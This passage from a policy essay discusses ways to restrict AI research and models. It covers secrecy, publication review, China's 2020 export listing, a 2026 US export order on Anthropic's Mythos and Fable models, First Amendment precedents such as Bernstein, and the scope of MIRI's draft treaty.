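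Keeping algorithms secret delays others but gives no assurance that they have not caught up. Governments can require stronger security against hackers, but Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to protect. Stealing a model's weights means moving a very large file, whereas an employee can remember the main idea behind a new optimiser. Secrecy also makes it harder for regulators to measure progress when developers stop describing their methods.

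Researchers could also agree not to publish certain results. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists drew up voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. AI researchers would find a similar agreement harder to keep because they seldom know how useful a method will be until somebody tests it at scale, whereas biologists could name the organisms whose DNA was too dangerous to clone.

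Published research has helped companies catch up. DeepSeek-V3, for example, relied heavily on published methods from outside China. If their inventors had kept them secret, DeepSeek would have had to do much more of the research itself, but so would every American company that used the same methods.

A stricter option is to make researchers submit their work for official review before publication. American law has precedents for this. Since 1946 the Atomic Energy Act has treated information on nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody creates it, even in a private laboratory, a rule known as "born secret". Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid an inventor to disclose or even use an invention described in a patent application. It has issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography. Neither law prevents a foreign researcher from making the same discovery.

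### TikTok's algorithm and Anthropic's models

Export controls restrict the spread of technology across borders while leaving research at home legal. Governments have applied them to two well-known AI products.

In August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China revised its list of export-controlled technologies. It added 23 items, according to Caixin Global's *China Fights Back With Potential Spoiler for US TikTok Takeover* (2020). One was "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis", in the translation from CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog*. Companies now needed permission to export it. Pillsbury's *China Tightens Technology Export Control Rules* advised that ByteDance might need approval if the sale included algorithms on the list.

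The listing was a control on algorithms, defined by what they do. Its wording does not distinguish TikTok's system from a bookshop's program for recommending novels. It did not need to, because Beijing knew which company and sale were involved and could decide the case without measuring how advanced the algorithm was. The listing could not stop foreign companies from writing their own recommendation systems. Instagram had launched Reels, its rival to TikTok, earlier the same month.

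The American case concerned trained models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting "the Mythos or Fable models" or giving any foreign national access to them. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the weakness narrow and said that other public models could find the same software flaws.

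The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export to that person's country. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers the same day. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

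The legal basis is doubtful. The letter cited powers to set interim controls on emerging technologies and to require licences for specific exports, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). But most of Anthropic's customers never receive a copy of the model. They send it questions over the internet and get answers back. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that such access is an export. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* considers it novel to apply rules written for separate transfers to a service that anyone can use at any time.

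The Biden administration had earlier tried a more conventional way to control models. According to Lawfare, its AI Diffusion Rule briefly put model weights on the export control list. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model independently, so sending weights abroad is much closer to an ordinary export.

| Measure | What it controls | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
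| MIRI's draft treaty | Algorithms: their discovery, teaching and publication | Existing models and narrow applications |
| China's listing, 2020 | Algorithms: the export of recommendation technology | Rival systems developed abroad |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Trained models: the export of weights | Published training methods |
| US order, June 2026 | Trained models by its wording, mainly a service in effect | Anthropic's other models and its training methods |

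On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the order's controls on both models. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, inform the government of malicious activity and work with it on future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026).

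Critics objected mainly to the procedure. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticizes the government for not having published any criteria. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the process to be transparent and set out in statute. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider such improvised regulation less accountable and less stable than ordinary rules. The US encryption rules at least had a published key length that exporters could check, whereas Anthropic had no comparable way to tell which of its models needed a licence.

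Chinese officials may impose their own controls. According to a July 2026 column in Business Standard, the Ministry of Commerce had met technology companies to discuss whether to ban exports of their best models.

### Is an algorithm speech?

In the United States, a ban on sharing algorithms would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The main precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as a doctoral student at Berkeley in the early 1990s. The government told him he needed an export licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995. In 1996, a federal court ruled first that source code is speech, and then that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

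A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed in May 1999, by two votes to one. The court withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Bernstein's victory therefore left no binding appeals ruling. A different appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

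EFF, the civil-liberties group that supported Bernstein, now argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns. The argument is strongest for algorithms. A paper or lecture that explains a new form of attention is speech on any ordinary view, yet MIRI's treaty would forbid it if the technical body classed the work as prohibited. The source code for the method is close to what Bernstein wanted to publish. The argument is weaker for weights, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation. A paid service is even further from Bernstein's case, although its users could argue that they have a right to receive the information it provides.

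The government can sometimes regulate even protected speech. Scher and colleagues rely on the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons, but they acknowledge that its constitutionality is unresolved. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A court might accept limits on a training method if the government could show a comparable danger, but that would be difficult to prove when nobody can predict what a method will do at scale. A ban on running certain experiments would probably be easier to defend than a ban on describing them, since training a model is conduct as well as expression.

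### Which research would a ban cover?

The draft treaty restricts methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" reduce compute, but gives no figures for either. These words would be hard to apply to a method like FlashAttention, because it speeds up models that read medical scans as well as frontier chatbots. The treaty exempts specific applications, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers a tool that serves both specific and general uses.

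Scher and colleagues would let the technical body answer researchers' questions and revise the definitions, much as a US agency decides what counts as a nuclear secret. Developers could also register their plans in advance, so that few people would break the rules by accident. This would settle individual cases, but it would also give officials wide discretion. A project that was legal when it began could become a crime before it finished. EU governments were unwilling to let the Commission update a list of AI techniques on its own, even though that list carried no threat of prison.

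Safety research would suffer too. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from human judgements, partly because they wanted systems to follow people's intentions. The method later helped turn language models into useful assistants, so officials enforcing the treaty would have had good reason to prohibit it. Scher and colleagues reply that a long halt would give safety researchers the time they lack, and that the damage outside AI should be negligible. Researchers could keep studying existing models, but they might be unable to test a promising safety method if it also made models more capable.

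Scher warns that governments could also abuse the monitoring tools to carry out political repression or suppress legitimate research. The draft argues that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power.

That defence, like most of the case for the treaty, depends on the belief that superintelligence could arrive soon and has about a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Someone who accepts both claims can reasonably tolerate vague rules, imperfect inspections and some lost science. For a government mainly worried that its compute threshold is out of date, the same measures would be far more burdensome than revising the threshold.
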